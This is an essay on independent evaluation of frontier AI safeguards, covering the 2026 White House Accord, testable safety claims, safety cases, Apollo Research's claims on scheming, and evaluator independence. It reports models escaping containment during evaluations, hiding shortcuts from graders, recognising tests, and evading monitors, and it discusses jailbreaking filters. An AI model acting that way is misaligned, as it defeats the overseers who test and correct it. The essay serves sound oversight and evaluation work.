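On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
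- an internal team that checks that those controls operate as intended;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

As written, the third layer requires more than the Illinois audit does. An auditor who has to assess whether controls work can't just check that staff followed a procedure. In the example above, the auditor would have had to attack the filter. The Accord also covers training, so a hacking exercise on an unreleased model falls within its scope.

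The Accord's weakness is that nobody can enforce it. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump described it as morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called it a formal version of industry self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". The text leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law later.

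The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists these deadlines, with SpaceX now in xAI's place among the companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for finishing the audits.

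This order is awkward for the auditor, who may be hired a month before the company has standards to audit against. An auditor who signs in December should either agree on test criteria in the contract or reserve the right to judge the standards. Otherwise the company could write standards it already meets.

### Should outside evaluation be mandatory?

Supporters of binding rules point out that a voluntary system lets a company decline an evaluation when it would be most embarrassing. The Daily Herald reported that when Pritzker signed SB 315, he argued that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation rather than "allow a handful of actors to evade accountability". Binding rules also protect careful developers. If only one company delays a launch for red-teaming, its competitors gain several weeks, but the delay is much less of a disadvantage if the law requires the same of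 all of them.

A mandate could also help create the evaluators needed to carry it out. The think tank interface argues that requiring independent evaluation by default would give new evaluation organisations the certainty to enter the market, and it wants the EU's AI Office to accredit them. When evaluation is voluntary, demand can disappear if a developer's budget or leadership changes, which makes it hard for evaluators to hire specialists.

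The Trump administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, an approach the vice president praised, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. There are also practical reasons for this approach. Testing methods change within months, so a law that specified them in 2026 could leave evaluators running obsolete tests in 2028. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so a sudden mandate might send the work to firms that can complete a checklist but can't bypass a safety filter. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, depend on prerequisites that the blueprint doesn't state.

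Voluntary evaluations have also come sooner than legally required ones. METR's exercise at Anthropic took place almost two years before the first Illinois audit is due. No American statute would have required the exercise, so it depended on Anthropic's agreement, and another company could have refused.

The objections about scarce evaluators and changing methods apply mostly to a badly written mandate. A law could require outsiders to test safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold, require the developer to publish the result, and let the evaluator choose the attacks. The EU Code comes closest, and its exception for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator deals with the shortage. That exception needs policing, because a developer could search half-heartedly or offer terms that no serious evaluator would accept. SB 315 gives regulators less to enforce, but its audits will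 at least show what developers do in practice to keep their promises about outside testing.

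## Turning a safeguard into a claim that can be tested

In the example of the audited filter, most people would call the evaluator's 70 usable answers a failure, but the developer could reply that it had promised only to stop known jailbreaks, or that few attackers would spend three days on the task. They can't settle the argument because nobody wrote down beforehand what the filter had to achieve. An evaluation therefore starts by replacing a statement like "the safeguards are adequate" with a claim that evidence could refute.

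### The parts of a testable claim

A testable claim has five parts. The table gives one example for a misuse safeguard and one for an internal-use safeguard, with invented numbers.

| Part | Chatbot filter | Agent monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Usable answers to questions about growing dangerous viruses | An agent switches off its own logging |
| Actor or model behaviour | A biology graduate who has read about jailbreaks online | A coding agent acting without any instruction to do so |
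| Safeguard | Refusal training and filters together | The monitor and the staff who respond to its alerts |
| Conditions of use | An ordinary paid account, any language, up to 20 hours of effort | Every agent session in the company, including test runs |
| Threshold for failure | More than 5 of 100 questions answered | More than 2 of 100 planted attempts missed |

Vague claims about a safeguard tend to mislead readers about when it is used. In July 2026, OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors but wasn't running them on the cybersecurity evaluations from which its models escaped. "We monitor our agents" would have sounded true, but anyone who had to write "We monitor every agent session, including test runs" would have needed to check whether the monitors were running during evaluations.

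The evaluator and developer should fix the threshold before testing, for the same reason that medical researchers register the main outcome of a trial before they see the data. If the graduate gets seven answers and there is no threshold, the developer can decide that seven is tolerable, drop two questions as unrepresentative, or mark two of the answers as too vague to help anyone. Any of these decisions might be reasonable, so it's hard to object to them afterwards. The two sides should also agree in advance who grades the answers, what counts as usable, and what happens if the developer patches the filter halfway through.

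The threshold also determines how much testing the claim needs. If a safeguard fails with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of surviving *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A safeguard that fails 3% of the time would survive 100 attempts about one time in twenty, so 100 attempts without a failure rule out a failure rate of 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not a slightly lower one. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 attempts without a failure.

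Real attackers learn from their failures, however, so their attempts aren't independent. One discovery can raise the success rate from almost 0% to almost 100%. For a determined attacker, it often makes more sense to define the threshold by effort, such as the hours of skilled work needed to find a reliable way past the safeguard.

### The UK institute's five principles

*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, by the Safeguards Team of the UK's AI Security Institute, sets out five steps and includes a template of questions for developers to answer. Each step produces a written record that an outsider can examine.

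1. **State the requirements.** The developer turns the rules in its safety framework or usage policy into requirements for its safeguards. A rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. The AI Security Institute recommends adding which attackers the developer has in mind and what it assumes about them. This step produces a list of requirements.
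2. **Establish a safeguards plan.** The developer lists and describes the safeguards it intends to use in the deployed system. It may withhold commercially sensitive details from some readers. This step produces a description of the thing under test, without which an evaluator can't tell whether a safeguard is missing or has merely failed.
3. **Document evidence of sufficiency.** The evidence may come from red-teaming the whole system or one component, from running the safeguards on existing datasets of harmful requests, or from automated attacks by other AI systems. Outsiders should either gather some of this evidence or assess what the developer gathered. This step produces a file of results.
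4. **Plan regular reassessment.** A filter that works at launch may fail a month later, when somebody publishes a new jailbreak. This step produces a plan for retesting.
5. **Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.** The developer combines everything into a written justification that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them. The institute would like outsiders to review and criticise this document, and sees value in a public version, with redactions if necessary.

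The requirements come before the evidence, which makes it harder to choose requirements that fit the results. But the institute's summary of the steps contains no explicit rule that developers set a failure threshold in advance. The sample requirement in the first step, that safeguards must prevent cyberattacks, has no threshold, and taken literally, it would be refuted by a single failure of the safeguards. An evaluator who follows the principles should insist on a number or a level of effort at that first step, because by the fifth everyone will know what threshold the safeguards can meet.

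### From a claim to a decision

A safety case links a refuted claim to the developer's decision about whether to release a model, which the refutation alone doesn't settle. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One common format separates claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them.

For the chatbot, the top claim might be that a public release won't noticeably raise the risk of a biological attack. Three smaller claims could support it:

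- a biology graduate can't get past the filter in 20 hours;
- the developer bans most people who keep trying before they reach 20 hours;
- staff close any newly published jailbreak within two days.

The evidence would be a red-teaming report, records of past bans and a log of past repairs. There must also be an argument for why these three claims are enough. One possible argument is that most people who want to make a biological weapon lack the skill to get past the filter, and those who have the skill don't need a chatbot. Someone could accept all the evidence and still dispute that argument.

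Setting the case out like this shows which claims depend on others. If red-teamers break the filter in six hours, the first claim is false and the top claim loses its support. The developer can then repair the filter and test it again, or restrict the model to vetted laboratories. Restricting access changes the conditions of use, so the case would need a new claim about how well the vetting works. If the developer does neither, it should not release the model.

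The AI Security Institute also argues that a developer that bases its thresholds on measured safeguard effectiveness can make transparent decisions about who gets access to a model. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues wrote *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse* because existing evaluations produced a patchwork of evidence that was hard to connect to real decisions. In their example, red-teamers estimate how much effort it takes to evade a hypothetical developer's safeguards, and the developer enters that estimate into an "uplift model" of the remaining risk.

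A safety case can also be persuasive but wrong. The Frontier Model Forum lists common flaws for reviewers to look for, including selective use of favourable results, circular arguments, and overconfidence that attackers won't find a simple trick. Another is treating a lack of evidence of a problem as evidence that there is no problem, which is especially tempting when a test finds nothing.

### Choosing the kind of outside assessment

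The Forum gives outside assessments three functions, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders check how the developer ran its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions. They may rerun some of the tests, which is most useful when a result is surprising or close to a threshold. Reruns can expose scoring errors or a model whose answers change with small changes in wording. However, they require nearly the same version of the model and the exact original procedure, which are often hard to obtain. Outsiders can instead review the method, for example by asking whether a capture-the-flag exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or only skill at puzzles. This works best early, while the developer can still change the design. At the end, they can review the whole safety case. This may catch a bad inference that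 no test would reveal, but the reviewers rely on documents that describe how the safeguards were designed, which may not match how they actually run.

In robustness assessments, outside testers choose their own methods, including adversarial attacks. In the example of the audited filter, rerunning the developer's test would only have confirmed its good result, and a tester had to use her own methods to get past the filter. Which attackers testers should imitate depends on how the model is released. The Frontier Model Forum suggests concentrating on sophisticated adversaries for a model with limited distribution, while for a widely available one testers must also consider what unskilled users could achieve through persistence. These assessments are slow and depend heavily on the testers' skill, and even expert teams may miss an attack that somebody finds after launch.

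Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or staff it lacks. A biosecurity specialist might help the developer work out which laboratory steps an amateur would find hardest, and so which questions the filter most needs to block. This suits a developer that doesn't yet know enough to write a good claim, but it shouldn't count as an independent check.

The Forum thinks targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, and suggests adding a robustness assessment for a model that is approaching or past one. That is sensible, though it is the developer who finds that a model is far from a threshold, so that finding is a good first thing to confirm.

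### Apollo Research's four claims

A testable claim is harder to write about a model's inclinations than about a filter. In a pilot at OpenAI that began in November 2026, Apollo Research is trying to write one for scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Some of the groundwork comes from *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024), which sketched how a developer could argue that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through scheming.

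Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) narrows the subject to subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. Apollo argues that to continue safely, a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence. OpenAI adopted these claims for the pilot with some changes of wording. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's version in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

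**Training did not incentivise subversion.** Reinforcement learning rewards a model for scoring well, and a model can sometimes score well by deceiving or disabling whatever does the scoring. Apollo Research proposes checking for this by examining checkpoints saved during training, records of the model's attempts at training tasks, the reward signals, and the developer's responses to warning signs. A task on which the model got a higher reward by hiding a shortcut from the grader would count against the claim, especially if the behaviour became more common from one checkpoint to the next. A large training run will probably contain a few such cases, so the claim needs a threshold. Neither Apollo's wording nor OpenAI's includes one.

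Even if the assessors find nothing, the model may have fooled the grader so well that its success looks honest in the records. Rewards that were given correctly also don't show what the model learned from them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in joint work by Apollo and OpenAI, recall an agent that developers rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. According to Apollo Research, its work with OpenAI has also shown that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning continues. This is an unintended effect of training rather than subversion by the model.

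EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". A clean result for that part would leave the claim untested for the rest.

**Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion.** One clear case could refute this claim, such as a model secretly adding examples that would make its successor harder to monitor when assessors ask it to prepare the successor's training data. The assessors would need to repeat the result and rule out the possibility that the model misunderstood the test. OpenAI describes models that correctly recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it rewards obeying dangerous instructions. Bad behaviour in such a test may come from a wrong guess about what the examiner wants.

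A null result is weaker evidence than a positive one, partly because the model may recognise that it is being tested. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* similarly argues that searching hard for terrible behaviour might provide strong evidence that a model is scheming, but not very strong evidence that it isn't.

Apollo and OpenAI word this claim differently. Apollo's version is that strong tests suggest the model has no *propensity* for subversion, while OpenAI's is that the tests don't elicit any. OpenAI's version is easier to establish, and a reader could easily mistake it for Apollo's. "Strong" also needs a definition. One option is to call tests strong if they can pick out a model that was deliberately trained to scheme and then hidden among ordinary models.

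**Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.** The evidence for this claim is the record of what agents did during that use. An agent that disabled a monitor, or tampered with an experiment on its successor, would refute it. Arguably the Hugging Face incident already refutes it for some OpenAI models, since they got around the restrictions meant to contain them. That depends on whether "internal use" includes evaluations and whether getting out of a sandbox counts as subverting a control mechanism. Anyone making the claim should specify both points and name the models and dates it covers.

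A search of the records may find nothing because there was nothing to find or because it missed something. A search that catches 80% of attempts would miss a single attempt one time in five, but would miss all of three independent attempts less than one time in a hundred. It is therefore much better at ruling out frequent attempts than rare ones. This calculation fails if the model hides every attempt in the same way, and it doesn't cover sessions that nobody logged or searched. For example, Anthropic's first search of its evaluation runs missed the transcripts of a fourth incident.

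**Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.** This claim is about what *would* happen if a model tried subversion, so assessors can't test it by waiting. They have to create cases in which they know a model is working against its overseers, then check whether its chain of thought reveals this and whether the monitor notices. Every case in which the reasoning looks innocent counts against the claim.

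Even if the monitor catches every planted case, those cases may be easier to spot than real ones, particularly if the assessors instructed the model to misbehave and it wrote down its plan. A model may also act on something it never writes down, which is why Apollo Research wants evaluators to be able to examine a model's internal workings as well as its text. Written reasoning can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI found that, by the end of one stage of training, some models' reasoning about tests was so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in an alignment evaluation. The monitor's test result applies only to the checkpoints tested, because further training could make the reasoning harder to follow.

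The four claims cover some of one another's gaps. For example, records of internal use show how a model behaves when it may not suspect a test, which partly makes up for the weakness of the second claim. But a model that could reliably hide its reasoning might pass the tests, leave no trace in the records and evade the monitor, so null results on the last three claims are less independent than they look. Only the training evidence would remain, and Meinke's complaint about scope weakens that evidence the most.

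### Is the science ready for "verification"?

Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the independent investigation into the Hugging Face incident, objects to this whole approach. She argues that the science is too young for outsiders to speak of "verification", and that publishing the evidence should come first.

The problems with Apollo's four claims support her on the first point. For three of them, nobody knows how to conclude with much confidence that something is absent because a test didn't find it. Readers told that an independent body has "verified" that a model doesn't scheme will probably assume more certainty than any current test can provide. Published evidence would let other researchers propose explanations that the evaluator missed, and it would remain useful after the claim, or the model, was out of date.

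Confidentiality is one reason to start from claims, and one reason Brundage and colleagues centre their proposal for audits on verifying developers' claims. When the public can't see the evidence, as with much of METR's October report on Anthropic, a precise claim that an outsider has assessed is more useful than a general impression.

Claims also make selective reporting harder. Without them, a developer can publish a lot of evidence but leave out anything awkward, and readers won't know what to ask for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a design based on "verifying or falsifying" developers' safety claims. Falsifying a claim is much easier than verifying it, because one well-documented case of sabotage can refute a claim even when the science is young.

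Cotra's objection is therefore strongest against the word "verified". It is also much stronger for claims about scheming than for claims about a filter, whose failures an evaluator can at least count. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) more modestly describes outside evaluations as providing "additional evidence" for claims. An evaluator could keep the claims but use that language, reporting that certain tests failed to refute a claim and publishing as much of the evidence as the developer allows.

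A claim-based evaluation can still miss harms that nobody thought to make a claim about. Before July 2026, a list of OpenAI's safety claims might well have omitted agents organising themselves on a message board. Alongside Apollo's assessment, OpenAI's programme includes a more open-ended one by METR. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Anyone who commissions a claim-based evaluation should reserve some of the time for that kind of search.

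## Choosing evaluators and protecting their independence

At present, developers usually choose who tests their claims. A developer may also pay the evaluator, decide whether to invite it back, buy other services from it and later hire its staff. An evaluator with such ties can still write an honest report, but each tie gives it a reason to be lenient, and readers can't tell whether it was lenient unless they can see the evidence.

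### Who chooses the evaluator and who pays

Suppose three firms offer to red-team a developer's filter. Two have a record of breaking filters, and the third usually reports that filters hold. The developer can seek a favorable result without bribery by hiring the third firm, and the other two will work out why they lost the contract. Banning payment by result, as Illinois does for its audits, doesn't remove the incentive to report favorably, because the evaluator still wants next year's contract.

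One protection is central assignment, in which a regulator or another outside body picks the evaluator. Another is pooled funding, in which a common fund pays evaluators a set fee, so no developer can reward or punish them. Both have drawbacks. The body that assigns evaluators needs enough expertise to match them to the subject being evaluated, and developers will lobby it. A pool needs a law or an agreement among competitors to fill it, and evaluators will skimp on the work if the fee is too low.

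### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these two protections comes from audits of factory pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire and pay an auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and fresh certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking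 all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers left 240 under the old system and randomly selected the other 233 for a new one, which had four parts:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees;
- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings;
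- in the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also remeasured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, which allowed a direct comparison.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just under the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
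| Engineers' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants reduced it most.

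Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution under the new one. So the improvement didn't come merely from attracting more honest auditors. This suggests that choosing evaluators of good character may not be enough to solve the problem.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts as a package, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts reinforce one another. If plants chose their auditors, auditors could still win work by being known as lenient, even with occasional rechecks. If nobody rechecked the readings, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor.

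### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors, but the incentive they studied also exists in AI. From 2028, large developers in Illinois will hire and pay their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants did. The trial also suggests that qualifications, rotation and the threat of being struck off are not enough to keep auditors honest, since Gujarat had all three when its auditors were filing false reports.

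The remedy is harder to apply to AI. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the trial, and any of them could measure the same pollutants. AI has far fewer evaluators, and they specialise in different things. A second engineer can also return to the same chimney ten days later and take a comparable reading, but two competent red teams may honestly reach different results on the same filter because one of them thought of a better attack. Gujarat's regulator also had real power over the plants and had cut off the utilities of about one in ten in the year before the trial, whereas an American AI developer can refuse most evaluations without penalty.

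A commissioning body could still borrow the idea of rechecks by having someone plant ten known weaknesses in a copy of an agent monitor and counting how many the evaluator finds, or by having a second evaluator repeat a random fifth of the first one's tests. If it links pay to accuracy, it should penalise false alarms as well as missed flaws, because an evaluator paid for every flaw it reports would have a reason to exaggerate. A low price can also be a warning sign, because an auditor who offers to examine a developer's safeguards for less than the work could cost probably doesn't plan to do all of it.

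### Who can end the engagement

An evaluator that takes no money from the developer still needs access to its models. If the developer can withdraw access at will, the evaluator may worry about losing it after publishing an embarrassing report.

A fixed-term contract helps protect the evaluator's independence if the developer can end it early only for stated reasons, such as a security breach. A board committee, rather than the team whose safeguards are being tested, could decide whether to end the contract early, and the contract could let the evaluator announce that the work ended early. The drawback is that a developer may have to put up with a slow or unhelpful evaluator until the term runs out. A contract also can't force the developer to renew, which only a legal duty or a central assignment system could do.

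Using several evaluators gives each one less reason to please the developer, because a lenient report looks bad if another team finds a flaw it left out. This works only where their assignments overlap. If one team attacks a filter while another reads agent logs, neither can expose the other's leniency. Every extra team also takes staff time and adds another way for secrets to leak, so it makes sense to duplicate only the tests that a release decision depends on.

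### Other business, personal ties and future jobs

An evaluator that also sells a developer other services could lose that income if its evaluation is unfavorable, and it may have to review its own work. Irregular, for example, would have a conflict of interest in judging whether the cybersecurity tests it ran for Anthropic and Meta were properly contained. Barring evaluators from other significant business with the developer avoids these conflicts, but it excludes some of the firms that know the developer's systems best.

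People also move between evaluators and developers. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, and Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, before they joined OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise in both directions, but they mean evaluators may be assessing a former or future employer.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds gaps in the independence requirements of AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. He objects that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, that it is too lenient about ties to family and friends, and that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his invented example, a man leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, who still works there, and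 founds an evaluation organisation. Their father, an investor in the company, funds the organisation through his charity. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary.

A cooling-off period would address the conflict of interest created by a possible job offer. Evaluators might have to wait a year before joining a company they had assessed, and people leaving a developer might have to wait as long before assessing it. In such a small field, these waits make it harder to find good evaluators. Former employees often know best where to look for problems, and specialists may turn down evaluation work if it rules out their best-paid alternative for a year. One compromise is to let a recent employee suggest where to look but have someone else write the conclusions. Family ties call for a stricter rule because waiting doesn't remove them, and the evaluating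 organization should assign somebody else.

Disclosure costs much less, but readers learn only that a conflict exists and have to guess how much it mattered. Disclosure works best before the client signs the contract, when they can still choose another evaluator.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

After several chief executives called for embedded evaluators in September 2026, the Forum published an open letter on what would make such evaluations credible. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The letter sets five conditions:

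1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. Frontier AI companies may not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or reward them according to their findings.
2. **Different viewpoints.** Each company hosts several expert organisations covering a range of risks, and lets them explain where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
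3. **Transparency.** Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact reports only for a limited time and on narrow grounds.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** Companies may not punish evaluators for unflattering findings, including through lawsuits, and evaluators need funding that will continue after such findings.
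5. **Access.** Evaluators get access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff.

These conditions restrict ownership and payment more firmly than selection. A company could meet all five and still choose the evaluators it expected to be most lenient, although hosting several would make that harder. The letter also has no cooling-off period, and it covers friendships and job offers only through the general duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts. The signatories acknowledge that the list is incomplete. Some of them work for evaluators, such as METR and Transluce, that would gain from more embedding, but the conditions would also restrict those organisations.

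### Government institutes, nonprofits and commercial firms

No type of evaluator avoids every conflict, so a client has to decide which weaknesses matter most for the job.

| | Expertise | Capacity | Main conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Technical staff, sometimes with access to secret knowledge about weapons | Public money, which a new government can cut | Ministers may want good relations with AI companies |
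| Donation-funded nonprofit | Often deep knowledge of one kind of risk | Usually a small staff | Donors' investments, personal ties and dependence on free access |
| Commercial firm | Varies widely, often stronger on procedures and records | Can hire as demand grows | Wants repeat business and may sell the client other services |

Government institutes don't need fees from developers, which makes them attractive for national security tests. But the British and American institutes have mostly depended on developers' cooperation, so they too could lose access. They can also make serious mistakes, as the UK institute did when its test agents took unauthorised action against real people.

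Commercial firms could supply more evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety and benchmarking groups too close to the leading AI companies, and that businesses which already evaluate AI are among the alternatives. One is the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, says many evaluations look only at performance and neglect questions such as how often models create software vulnerabilities. But a firm that tests AI products for business clients may not know how to find a scheming model, and it may want the leading AI companies as clients.

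Nonprofits that refuse payment avoid some of this pressure, but they have to find money elsewhere. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues for fair pay, so that the field can develop as larger, established industries have. Fees let an evaluator grow with demand, and relying on donations exposes it to the donors' interests. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares safety groups that depend on wealth from Anthropic to a research institute funded by the company whose drugs it tests. The institute becomes less able to say that a drug doesn't work, even if everyone is honest and the drugs are good.

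A developer that needs both a compliance audit and a test of its safeguards could have an accounting firm do the audit and a specialist nonprofit or government institute run the test. The specialists should report separately, so that the accounting firm can't soften their findings in a joint summary.

### The dispute over METR

An evaluator's independence can be hard to judge even when it is fairly open about its ties, as METR is. METR is funded mainly by donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. But it accepts "significant free tokens" from AI companies, meaning free use of their models, for its evaluations, research and engineering.

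In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier companies embed evaluators such as METR, and compared the arrangement to banking supervision. Gyges (2026) answered "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* The most serious objection was about personal ties. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked in a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges argued that METR would probably have to step aside under the legal standard for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

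Gyges also objects that METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and that the free tokens are worth millions of dollars. Another objection is to METR's funding, which includes ten million dollars from a programme at the RAND Corporation that Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker in AI safety, had funded. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects that the grantmaker expected the money to reach METR but admits to having no proof. Finally, Anthropic can ask METR to leave, whereas bank supervisors have the power of the state behind them.

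In Curi's article, METR's spokesperson responded to similar criticism, though not to Gyges by name. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. The spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. If evaluators had to disclose relatives' pending appointments, readers could check the timing themselves. AI companies and safety officials argued more broadly that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models.

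METR once disclaimed the role that Amodei now proposes for it. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement, about informal pilots with much older models, in which METR said it had not meant to claim that it was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". METR has since taken on larger assignments, and in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Those six would be about a sixth of METR's staff by Gyges's count, but they are a tiny team for a company of Anthropic's size.

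METR's record is the best evidence in its favour. It found flaws in Anthropic's agent monitoring and rejected the reasoning in part of the company's February risk report. Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after Anthropic reviewed their draft in October. So METR is willing to criticise Anthropic, but it is harder to know whether it does so as readily as an unconnected evaluator would, because nobody independent of both organisations has rechecked its work the way Gujarat's engineers rechecked the auditors' work.

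Gyges is most persuasive on capacity and on Anthropic's power to end the arrangement, neither of which METR can fix alone. The tokens are a smaller problem, since nobody can test a model without using it, but METR also uses them for general research and engineering. METR could publish the tokens' value and pay for any it doesn't need for the evaluation. Its donation rule bars direct funding from employees of AI companies but not money from outside investors in those companies.

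Editorial control is another weak point. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 without pay and drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed this arrangement at the top of the page, but it is hard to reconcile with the Forum's condition of full editorial control.

Some critics think that evaluators without power mostly improve companies' public relations. A commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replied that lawmakers can more easily require evaluation once capable evaluators exist. That is a good reason to build up organisations like METR, but it doesn't justify calling them regulators in the meantime.

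### Whether staff can speak freely

Even an evaluator with no conflicts of interest depends on what the developer's employees are willing to say. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on it.

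OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons or link the dismissals to communication with METR.

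The three former employees give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that communicating with METR was his job. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, says that she had been given this access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the letter, he had been talking to people at other companies about commitments to keep AI models monitorable, had removed sensitive details from what he shared, and had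 kept his managers informed.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute from the public evidence. OpenAI may have good reasons for withholding details of a personnel investigation, and the three have their own reputations to defend. But the effect on other staff doesn't depend entirely on who is right. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was under way. An employee who hears this, and sees METR's main contact lose his job without a public explanation, has reason to say less to the next evaluator, who may never notice what was left out.

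The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or narrowing evaluators' access. The work with METR continued under the embedded assessments that OpenAI announced in November.

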